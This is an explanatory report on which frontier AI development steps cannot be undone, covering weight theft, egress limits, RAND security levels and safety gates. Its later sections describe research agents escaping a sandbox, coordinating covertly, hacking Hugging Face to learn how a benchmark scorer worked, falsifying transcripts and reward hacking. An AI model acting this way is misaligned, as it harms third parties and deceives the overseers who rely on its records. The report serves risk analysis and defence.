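# Which internal steps in frontier AI development cannot practically be undone

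## What it means for a development step to be irreversible

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, a company saves it many times, tests it, works with it and perhaps uses it to build the next one. Engineers can undo some of these steps with one command. Others are *practically irreversible*, meaning that nobody can undo their main effects, or at least not soon enough or cheaply enough to prevent most of the harm.

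Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Investigators could in principle track down every copy of a stolen file, but they may do so too late to prevent much of the harm. A convenient measure is the *recoverable share*, the fraction of the harm from a step that people can still prevent or repair afterwards. If a mistake causes harm H when nobody responds, and harm h remains after the best available response, the recoverable share is (H − h)/H. A leak that would cost $100 million if nobody responded and $80 million after a prompt response has a recoverable share of 20%. If the company notices the same leak a month late, the share may be close to zero.

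### The life of a frontier model

Work on a model begins with *pretraining*. Developers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust its internal numbers, the *weights*, until it predicts that data well. The trained model consists of these weights, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run.

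Hardware fails during long training runs, so engineers regularly save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at one moment in training, and restart from the latest one after a fault. Going back is routine at this step and almost no other in the sequence. But each checkpoint is also another copy of the weights. Barnett points out that ordinary training already spreads the weights over many chips and leaves numerous checkpoints in storage. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

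The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks involve tools such as a command line, so the model now takes actions as well as producing text. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A review at the end of pretraining can therefore miss abilities that the model acquires some weeks later.

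*Testing* happens during and after training. Evaluators measure what the model can do, including unwanted capabilities, and check whether it behaves as its developers intended. They usually work in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and the company's other systems.

Staff then get the model, often a small group first and most of the company later. This is *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it for work other than testing it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported in November 2026 that models at OpenAI gain access to the internet and to company systems at this point.

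Some of that work goes into a *successor*, a later model that developers build with the earlier one's help. Such help is now common. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports, from the companies' own figures, that AI agents write more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase and led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic has begun to treat this use as a separate step, with a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

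*Public release* comes last and takes two forms. A company can keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, in which case it can later withdraw the service. If it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. Some models may never be released in either form. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of the two companies fear certain unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

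### Four things that resist reversal

Copies held by others are the most obvious obstacle to undoing a development step. A company can erase its own disks but not anyone else's, and a copy works as well as the original.

*Effects of the model's actions* outlast the model. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected on its infrastructure in July 2026. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing. Switching off an intruding model ends the attack, but the victim still has to find out what the model read or changed. A less dramatic example is code that a model wrote for its company's systems, which stays in use after the model is gone.

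*Knowledge* is harder still to take back, because researchers who have seen a method work cannot unlearn it. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. This progress consists of better methods that reach the same ability with less computing power, and the published estimates he cites put the reduction at between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Even at the low end, a team that deleted a model could build an equally capable one two years later with a ninth of the computing power, if research had continued in the meantime.

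*Commitments that have become too costly to drop* are still physically possible to reverse. A company could take its AI agents off research tomorrow, but it has already arranged its staff, schedules and spending around them, and its rivals have not stopped using theirs. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a company loses more by holding back as automation proceeds, because a research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, which is increasingly the human one. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That figure gives a manager a strong reason to remove the next human check and only a weak reason to restore the last one. Barnett, writing about society as a whole, rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, a milder rating than he gives algorithmic progress. That seems right for companies too, since a board can pay to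 get out of a commitment, but no amount of money will make a published method secret again.

A single step can have several lasting effects. Broad staff access, for example, leads to altered systems, new research results and work habits that all remain after the company revokes the access.

### Four questions to ask of every step

1. **Can anyone restore the earlier state?** The state that matters is the one outside the computer as well as inside it. Reloading last week's checkpoint restores last week's weights and leaves untouched whatever the model did in between.

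2. **Can anyone verify the restoration?** A company may be sure that it has cleaned up and still have no way of proving it to a regulator or a rival. Sometimes it cannot be sure itself, for example when it does not know everything an intruder touched.

3. **Is reversal faster than the spread of harm?** OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to EconoTimes. Suppose that a model were copying a terabyte of weights to an outside server over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second. The whole transfer would take a little over 13 minutes, and in 35 seconds about 4% of the file would get through. The halt wins that race easily if someone gives the instruction at once. If the alarm takes a quarter of an hour, the file has gone, and the speed of the halt no longer makes any difference.

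4. **Who must agree to it?** Senior staff can approve the reversal of some steps on their own authority. For others they need customers, competitors, courts or foreign governments, any of whom may refuse. Agreement inside the company can also be hard to get when the reversal throws away months of work.

If evaluators find a checkpoint dangerous and it exists only on the laboratory's own machines, the company can almost entirely undo its creation by deleting it. Deletion restores the state that matters, in which nobody can run that model. Engineers can check their own storage, though they have to find the backups and stray copies from training. No harm spreads in the meantime, and the company's management can decide alone. The team still knows how it made the model, and the company can't recover the cost of the training run, which is a good reason to expect some reluctance to delete it.

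If someone has copied a model checkpoint to a server elsewhere, deleting the laboratory's own copy achieves almost nothing, because the other holder can still run the model, alter it or pass it on. Tracing a copy takes longer than making another. To undo the copying, every holder would have to agree to delete the model, including those the laboratory cannot identify.

Even in the favourable case, deletion is hard to verify. The laboratory may satisfy itself that no copy survives, but Barnett argues that it could not prove this to another state. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would not be enough, because someone might have extracted the weights through physical side effects of the hardware, such as its power use, and the developer is better placed to do that than any outsider. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so he rates even developing a catastrophically dangerous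 model as almost impossible to reverse, the same rating he gives to releasing one. His rating concerns what rival governments could accept as proof, and a company that only needs to protect itself from its own model needs less proof.

### Safety frameworks and decision gates

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these policies rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger further safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to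 help a novice make a biological weapon.

A framework constrains work where it sets a *decision gate*, a point at which work may not continue until someone has reviewed stated evidence and a person with authority has approved. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

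Irreversibility was part of the case for safety frameworks from early on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers them especially valuable for risks whose effects could be instantaneous or irreversible once triggered. Yet the early frameworks focused mostly on public release. They followed the approach of ordinary product safety, in which carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials before they sell anything, because the main danger is to the buyer. If most of the danger from AI comes from malicious customers or mass use, a check before release catches most of it. Outsiders can also see when a company releases a model, but few of them know when it gave the model to its staff.

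METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued against that analogy. A car in a locked factory endangers almost nobody, but a powerful model can endanger the public before its developer releases it. METR described three ways this could happen: thieves could steal the weights or the research secrets behind them, employees could misuse the model, or the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside machines, possibly during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these. METR still wanted such tests, but it also asked companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to secure one model's weights before building a stronger one.

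METR wrote in a footnote that training is "much less reversible" than internal use or public deployment. A company can end the risk from use by customers or staff by withdrawing the model, but the weights can still be stolen after training stops. This comparison holds for risks that last only as long as the use does. It leaves out the research results, altered systems, and successor models that the use has already helped produce. When these are counted, internal use looks considerably less reversible than METR allowed. Training looks somewhat more reversible than METR allowed, but only if the company holds every copy of the weights and is willing to delete them.

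The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already warned in 2023 that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm through leaks, theft or internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that the Seoul commitments asked companies to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". METR developed these scattered points into an objection to the whole arrangement. Three months later, in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems in-house first, and in some cases only in-house, and found that governance of such use "appears absent".

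OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given use of a model is acceptably safe. EconoTimes reported that by November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

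Earlier gates leave decision-makers with less evidence. Before pretraining there is no model to test, and Barnett stresses that nobody can say exactly what abilities a system will have until developers have trained it. He concludes that governments should act early and accept the uncertainty. A gate partway through reinforcement learning is a compromise because evaluators have a model to test, and if it fails, engineers can still go back to an earlier checkpoint, as long as the model has not acted on anything outside the sandbox and nobody else has a copy.

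## Theft and leaks of model weights

Deleting a dangerous checkpoint helps only while the company holds every copy. A stolen copy can run without any connection to the company, so the company cannot shut it down, and whoever holds it can make unlimited copies.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues from the American research organisation RAND, sets out what a thief gains by stealing a model's weights. To run the model, the thief needs only the weights, computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), whereas GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train.

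The thief also escapes the company's safeguards. Some, such as the filters that screen users' requests, run on the company's servers, so the thief never receives them. Others are part of the weights, because the company trained the model to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how someone with the weights could remove those and redistribute an unrestricted version.

Unauthorised access to a model is much easier to deal with than theft of its weights. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how an unauthorised group used a contractor's access in April 2026 to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then in limited release. In both cases the models stayed on the company's machines, so the company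 could cancel the access. Doing so would not undo anything the intruders had already done with the models, but it would prevent further use.

### Exposure before release

The risk of theft begins with the first checkpoint worth stealing. Delaney and Acharya point out that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each keep their models internal for months before releasing them. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition, and the company did not expect to release it for months. A rival that wanted to reach the frontier, rather than stay slightly behind it, would have to steal a model before its release.

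A decision gate placed only at public release would not cover models that are never considered for release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a model it called Model 2 and did not intend to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions of this kind.

Internal versions can also be more dangerous than the ones customers get. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay whose author also worked on *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, lists several types. Companies keep "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual trained refusals, for research and testing. They deliberately train some models to misbehave so that researchers can study how they behave, and train others on biological data to find out how dangerous a model could become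 in the wrong hands. The essay proposes that companies list and assess every internal model, and give stronger protection to any that is riskier than their best public model. It notes that companies may never evaluate some derivatives, in which case nobody would know that those models needed the protection.

A company can also reduce its exposure by keeping fewer copies. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways an organisation can lose its weights. Deleting unneeded checkpoints takes little effort and is one of the few security measures that still works if every other defence fails.

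### How long a terabyte takes to move

The size of the weights gives defenders some time. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters (individual weights) and that each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If S is the size of the file in bits and B the speed of the connection in bits per second, the transfer takes S/B seconds:

| Speed of outgoing connection | Time to send one terabyte |
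|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 250 kilobits per second | about a year |

Suppose also that the security team needs 24 hours to notice an unusual data transfer and stop it. At 1 gigabit per second, the whole model would be copied long before then. At 10 megabits per second, only about 11% would be, and a fragment of that size is of little use by itself. The company loses almost nothing if it stops the transfer at 11%, or even at 60%, but it loses the model if the transfer finishes even a minute before the team acts.

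This is the reasoning behind *egress limits*, caps on the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic announced preliminary limits in May 2025. Its systems can block traffic when unusually heavy bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expects eventually to set the caps so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would have great difficulty finishing the theft before someone noticed.

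*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes three speeds of leak. A fast leak finishes before anyone can intervene. One that takes days or weeks gives an incident-response team a chance to stop it. One that takes months or years may deliver a model no longer worth having. A limit on outbound data slows the thief, but the company still needs people to notice the leak and act on it in the time gained.

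Egress limits have weaknesses. A model with a tenth as many parameters takes a tenth of the time to copy out, so the same cap protects small models less. The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines that hold the weights. It doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so companies also control who can enter the building and require two people to authorise access to the weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic enforces its limits in the network, whereas RAND's fourth security level calls for enforcement in hardware, which is harder for an intruder to change remotely.

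The limits also restrict the company's own work. At 10 megabits per second, sending the model to the company's second data centre would take nine days. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose that companies carry anything above the cap on encrypted physical media, and they acknowledge that training one model across several sites might then become infeasible. Their design also assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the protected area, so it suits a model used mostly for research inside the company better than one that answers questions from millions of customers.

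### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew up its scale so that companies and governments could compare defences in the same terms. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They identified 38 distinct routes by which an attacker might get at the weights, in nine categories that range from flaws in software to the bribery of employees. With the experts' help they then scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Each security level is the set of defences needed against one of these classes:

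| Security level | Attackers that the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states' cyber forces, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same forces, in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, requiring only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority operations. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* gives attackers at SL4 about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and those at SL5 about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. It also estimates that states carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, against targets of all sorts. A company whose defences stop at SL3 is therefore exposed to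 operations that intelligence agencies carry out routinely.

The levels measure defences against attackers' abilities at a given time, and those abilities improve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen less well-resourced attackers in particular. Ten criminals with a capable model may be able to do what once took a much larger team, so a company that reached SL3 against the criminals of 2024 would have to keep improving its defences to stay at SL3.

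### The levels that companies have reached

No AI company has published an independent audit against RAND's scale, so the available ratings come from company statements and outside estimates. Delaney and Acharya reported in August 2025 that Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 described its security as "aligned with RAND SL2". In May 2025, Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies as a group at about SL3. An older, undated summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, placed most of them at SL2 or SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varies across the industry and that some developers have made no public commitments about it.

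According to all of these estimates, the leading companies can probably keep out criminals but cannot reliably keep out a determined state. Anthropic's own wording is consistent with this. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but adds that it cannot guarantee a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

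SL5 is several years away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* confirms that current best practice at frontier companies falls short of it. Thiergart and colleagues, who belong to that task force, want to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then activate it within six months of deciding to. Their draft, to which security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, concentrates on the requirements that take longest to prepare, such as buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, networks with no outside connection, and AI chips with security features that manufacturers take years to develop. The undated summary suggested that SL5 might take five years of research and development.

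Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives some idea of how hard it is to isolate networks. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and it postponed a study of them to free staff for more ordinary security improvements. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and tested how much this would reduce productivity, but it had done little on the physical side. The company plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, and it aims to broadly harden its internal systems by July 2027.

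These dates are late relative to how fast the companies expect AI to advance. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its own AI research. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both timetables hold, companies will have the models that most need SL5 one to two years before SL5 is available. More money alone would not eliminate this delay, because much of the wait is for construction and chip design. A company in this position could still avoid the risk of theft by delaying the model's training.

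Delaney and Acharya doubt that companies will solve the problem unaided. They consider SL5 too expensive for any single firm and expect isolated networks to slow research and discourage recruits. If only one company took these measures, it would fall behind its competitors. Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

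### Known leaks and intrusions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their day. The two statements are compatible if theft means a break-in. The clear leak was of LLaMA, a language model that Meta supplied in early 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody put the weights on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not retrieve them from the people who downloaded them. RAND's more doubtful case was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

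Other incidents exposed company information but, as far as anyone has reported, no weights. Delaney and Acharya describe a 2023 breach in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives often discussed confidential research, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). On 5 October, the engineering lead accused of planting it was allegedly still able to enter the room and look for it. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had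 improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, and neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of any leak. A hidden microphone could not have captured a terabyte of weights, but it could have picked up research ideas, some of which can leak in a brief conversation (RAND, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

Researchers from Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). They reached pay details and internal messages. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that the agents had not accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations, that its monitoring had detected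 some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed the access the same day.

Both outcomes are mildly encouraging. The weights seem to have been better protected than the conference room or the personnel records, as they should be. But in each case the main evidence that the weights are safe is the company's own account, and neither incident involved an attacker with the resources of a state. The absence of any public case of theft by a state is also weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of such operations they knew of had never become public. A criminal who stole a model would probably try to sell it or use it openly, but an intelligence agency would keep quiet, and the company might never find out.

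### Limits on the harm after a theft

Stealing a copy of a model's weights is about as irreversible as anything in AI development. The consequences of the theft are less certain, because stolen weights become outdated and running them at scale takes many chips.

LLaMA's leaked weights still exist, but hardly anyone has a reason to use them, since much better models are now free to download. A frontier model stolen today would also become outdated, perhaps faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. If that pace held, a thief who needed a year to extract a model through a tight egress limit would end up with one three doublings behind the newest.

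How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. A company or country that loses a technological lead to a thief can rebuild some of it by continuing its own research. The risk of misuse, however, does not shrink when better models appear, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as able to help in 2028. The theft stops making a difference only when the same ability is freely available elsewhere. If open models match the stolen one after nine months, the theft will have added to the danger for those nine months, and the world will be no safer afterwards because others will then have the same ability. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found in September 2026 that the open-weight models it had tested on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks were behind the frontier but often still capable enough to cause concern.

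Nine months is also a long time in cybersecurity. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that it now takes 10 hours to get from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it, down from 9.7 months in 2022. A thief with a strong hacking model could do most of the damage in the first few weeks. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before a release as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders use the new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. A theft takes that time away from defenders, and if nobody notices the theft, they don't know they need to hurry.

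A stolen model's ageing also matters less if the thief uses it for research. Whatever the model helps to discover remains useful after the model is obsolete, and the thief can train the stolen weights further. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that a successful theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. That seems too pessimistic if the thief only runs the model unmodified, because models improve so fast, but it is more plausible if the thief has a capable research organisation and the chips to use the model for research.

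The number of chips a thief has limits how much work it can get out of a stolen model. If one copy needs eight chips, a criminal group with 80 chips can run ten copies, and a state with 80,000 can run 10,000. To automate a large research programme or attack thousands of companies at once, a thief would need closer to 10,000 copies. American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, therefore reduce what some states could do with a stolen model, even if they cannot prevent the theft. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse customers they recognised as running stolen weights, but they could not stop a thief that has its own machines.

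A shortage of chips gives much less protection when a thief needs only a few good answers to cause harm. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $1 million pays for 200 billion tokens, far more than a small group would need to plan a single attack. The recoverable share of the harm is therefore highest when a thief with few chips wants the model for large-scale work, and it may be close to zero when a group wants help with one weapon.

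How far a theft or leak can be undone also depends on how many parties hold the weights. If the police catch an insider with the only stolen copy, the company may recover everything, although it can never be entirely sure that there was no other copy. A state that steals a model has good reasons not to share it, so the weights may stay in one place for years, where neither the company nor criminals can get them. After a public leak like LLaMA's, there is no single holder the company could negotiate with.

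### Comparison with deliberate release

Companies sometimes publish weights on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that once weights are public, the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and safeguards are relatively easy to remove. RAND concludes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. In these respects an open release is as irreversible as a theft, and it gives far more people access to the model.

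A deliberate release has safety advantages over a theft. The company chooses the version and the date, and it can remove dangerous material from the training data, test the model beforehand, and cancel the release if the results are bad. Because the release is public, defenders can study the same model that attackers have. A thief takes whatever is on the machine, which may be a helpful-only version that the company never intended to release. Closed models are also more capable on average than open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that stolen weights would pose similar risks to published ones, but potentially with none of the mitigations.

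If only one party holds a stolen copy of a modest model, the theft is probably a smaller problem than an open release, which would give the model to that party and everyone else. Theft of a frontier model without its safeguards could easily be worse than any release that a responsible company would approve. If such a model leaked to the public, it would spread as widely as an open release, but without the preparation that would precede one.

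Before publishing a model's weights, a company has to ask what the most dangerous person who downloads them could do. It has nearly as much reason to ask this about a model it plans to keep private if its defences would not stop a state from stealing the weights, and it should ask as soon as the model is capable enough to be worth stealing. One way to find out is to train a copy specifically for dangerous tasks and measure how well it performs them. This creates a second, more dangerous set of weights, which the company must either protect at least as well as the first or delete after the test.

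## Harm done by models during training and testing

Evaluators have to let a model attempt dangerous tasks to find out how well it performs them. In training and testing, models write and run programs, install software, and try another approach when the first one fails. In a working sandbox this leaves no lasting effects, because engineers can wipe it and start again. If the sandbox has a fault, the model's commands may reach other people's computers, and the company may not notice for days.

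Tests of dangerous abilities are riskier than ordinary ones because evaluators weaken the model's safeguards. If the model refuses to attack a practice target, they learn nothing about what someone who stole its weights could do after removing the refusals. OpenAI therefore ran its hacking tests without the filters and instructions that shape the model's behaviour for customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a later experiment, the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

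Refusals hide the ability that such a test measures, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts an engineer need not affect the score. OpenAI had such monitors on many of its training runs, but not on the tests that went wrong in July 2026. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

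### The July 2026 intrusion

The trouble started in May, two months before the attack, while OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents (running copies of a model, each with its own task and tools) were supposed to work alone and offline. On 12 May, one of them left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began to leave their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who led the response to later alarms did not understand its significance.

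OpenAI had two more chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were probing the research network, but the on-call responders advised that staff did not need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

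The isolation failed again the next day. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. They ran commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other companies' services. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports roughly 17,600 actions over five days in the intrusion.

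From 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after an alarm on 19 July. On 20 July it linked the activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face, and it announced its involvement the next day. Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and had disclosed it on 16 July.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

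OpenAI (2026) initially said in July that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR found a different main motive. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any exercise within hours of setting up the board. However, they had read the benchmark's published paper and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

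Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than a model with malicious goals of its own. The distinction matters for understanding the model, but it did not change the damage at Hugging Face. The agents' objections did not prevent the attack. Some wrote that it was unethical and left. One stopped because it judged the action unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

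SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports incidents similar to OpenAI's at Anthropic and Meta, all connected with tests by the security firm Irregular. In Anthropic's case, agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

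### What could be stopped, repaired or only disclosed

The effects of the July incident vary widely in how far anyone could reverse them:

| Effect | Available remedy | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacking systems | Stop the runs | Everything they did before the stop |
| Stolen credentials | Cancel and replace them | Whatever the agents did with them in the meantime |
| Servers under the agents' control | Rebuild them | Some doubt about changes that nobody found |
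| Private data and code that agents read or copied | Delete the known copies and tell the owner | Any copies that nobody knows about |
| A model whose training had rewarded cheating | Lock it away and train another | The cost of a new run |

The machines and credentials could be restored to their earlier state, but the information could not. Most of the stolen material probably stayed where OpenAI could find and delete it. However, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model that also took part, copied private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face, where anyone could have downloaded it. The owner can take the dataset down, but OpenAI can do nothing about copies already made beyond telling the owner that they may exist.

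Working out what the agents had done was harder than repairing the damage. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's code, and that the company found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. That is reassuring, since many other organisations depend on its software, but the search could have missed something. METR lacked records of a small fraction of the agents' activity, and it had so much material to read that it relied on AI tools it describes as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it checked. The falsifications were small, but investigators normally use such records to establish what a model did.

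OpenAI acted too late to protect Hugging Face. The alarm was raised at OpenAI eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, when the intrusion was already over. METR found that activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why they ended. OpenAI's eventual stop did help protect its own research cluster, which agents were still attacking.

OpenAI could stop its runs and lock away the model without anyone else's agreement, but it couldn't clean up other parties' systems. Hugging Face had to investigate and make repairs itself, and the owners of the other accounts had to secure them. They could not start until somebody told them there was a problem, so how much of the harm could be undone depended partly on how quickly OpenAI informed them.

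OpenAI has sometimes been slow to disclose incidents. TechSpot reports that one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, and that the authorities heard about it in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another case, in which agents used a public wiki to pass messages. OpenAI has since adopted a policy that lets any employee propose disclosing an incident.

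The table's last row concerns the model itself. *Reward hacking* is when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Training had reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar methods in July. A sandbox fault can therefore change a model's weights even if it harms nothing outside the company. Engineers can undo the change by going back to a checkpoint from before the problem began, if they know when it began. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the July model and withdrew researchers' access to it, but has not said that it deleted the model.

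### OpenAI's response from July to November

OpenAI first paused all research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, then reviewed the work piece by piece before allowing it to restart. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

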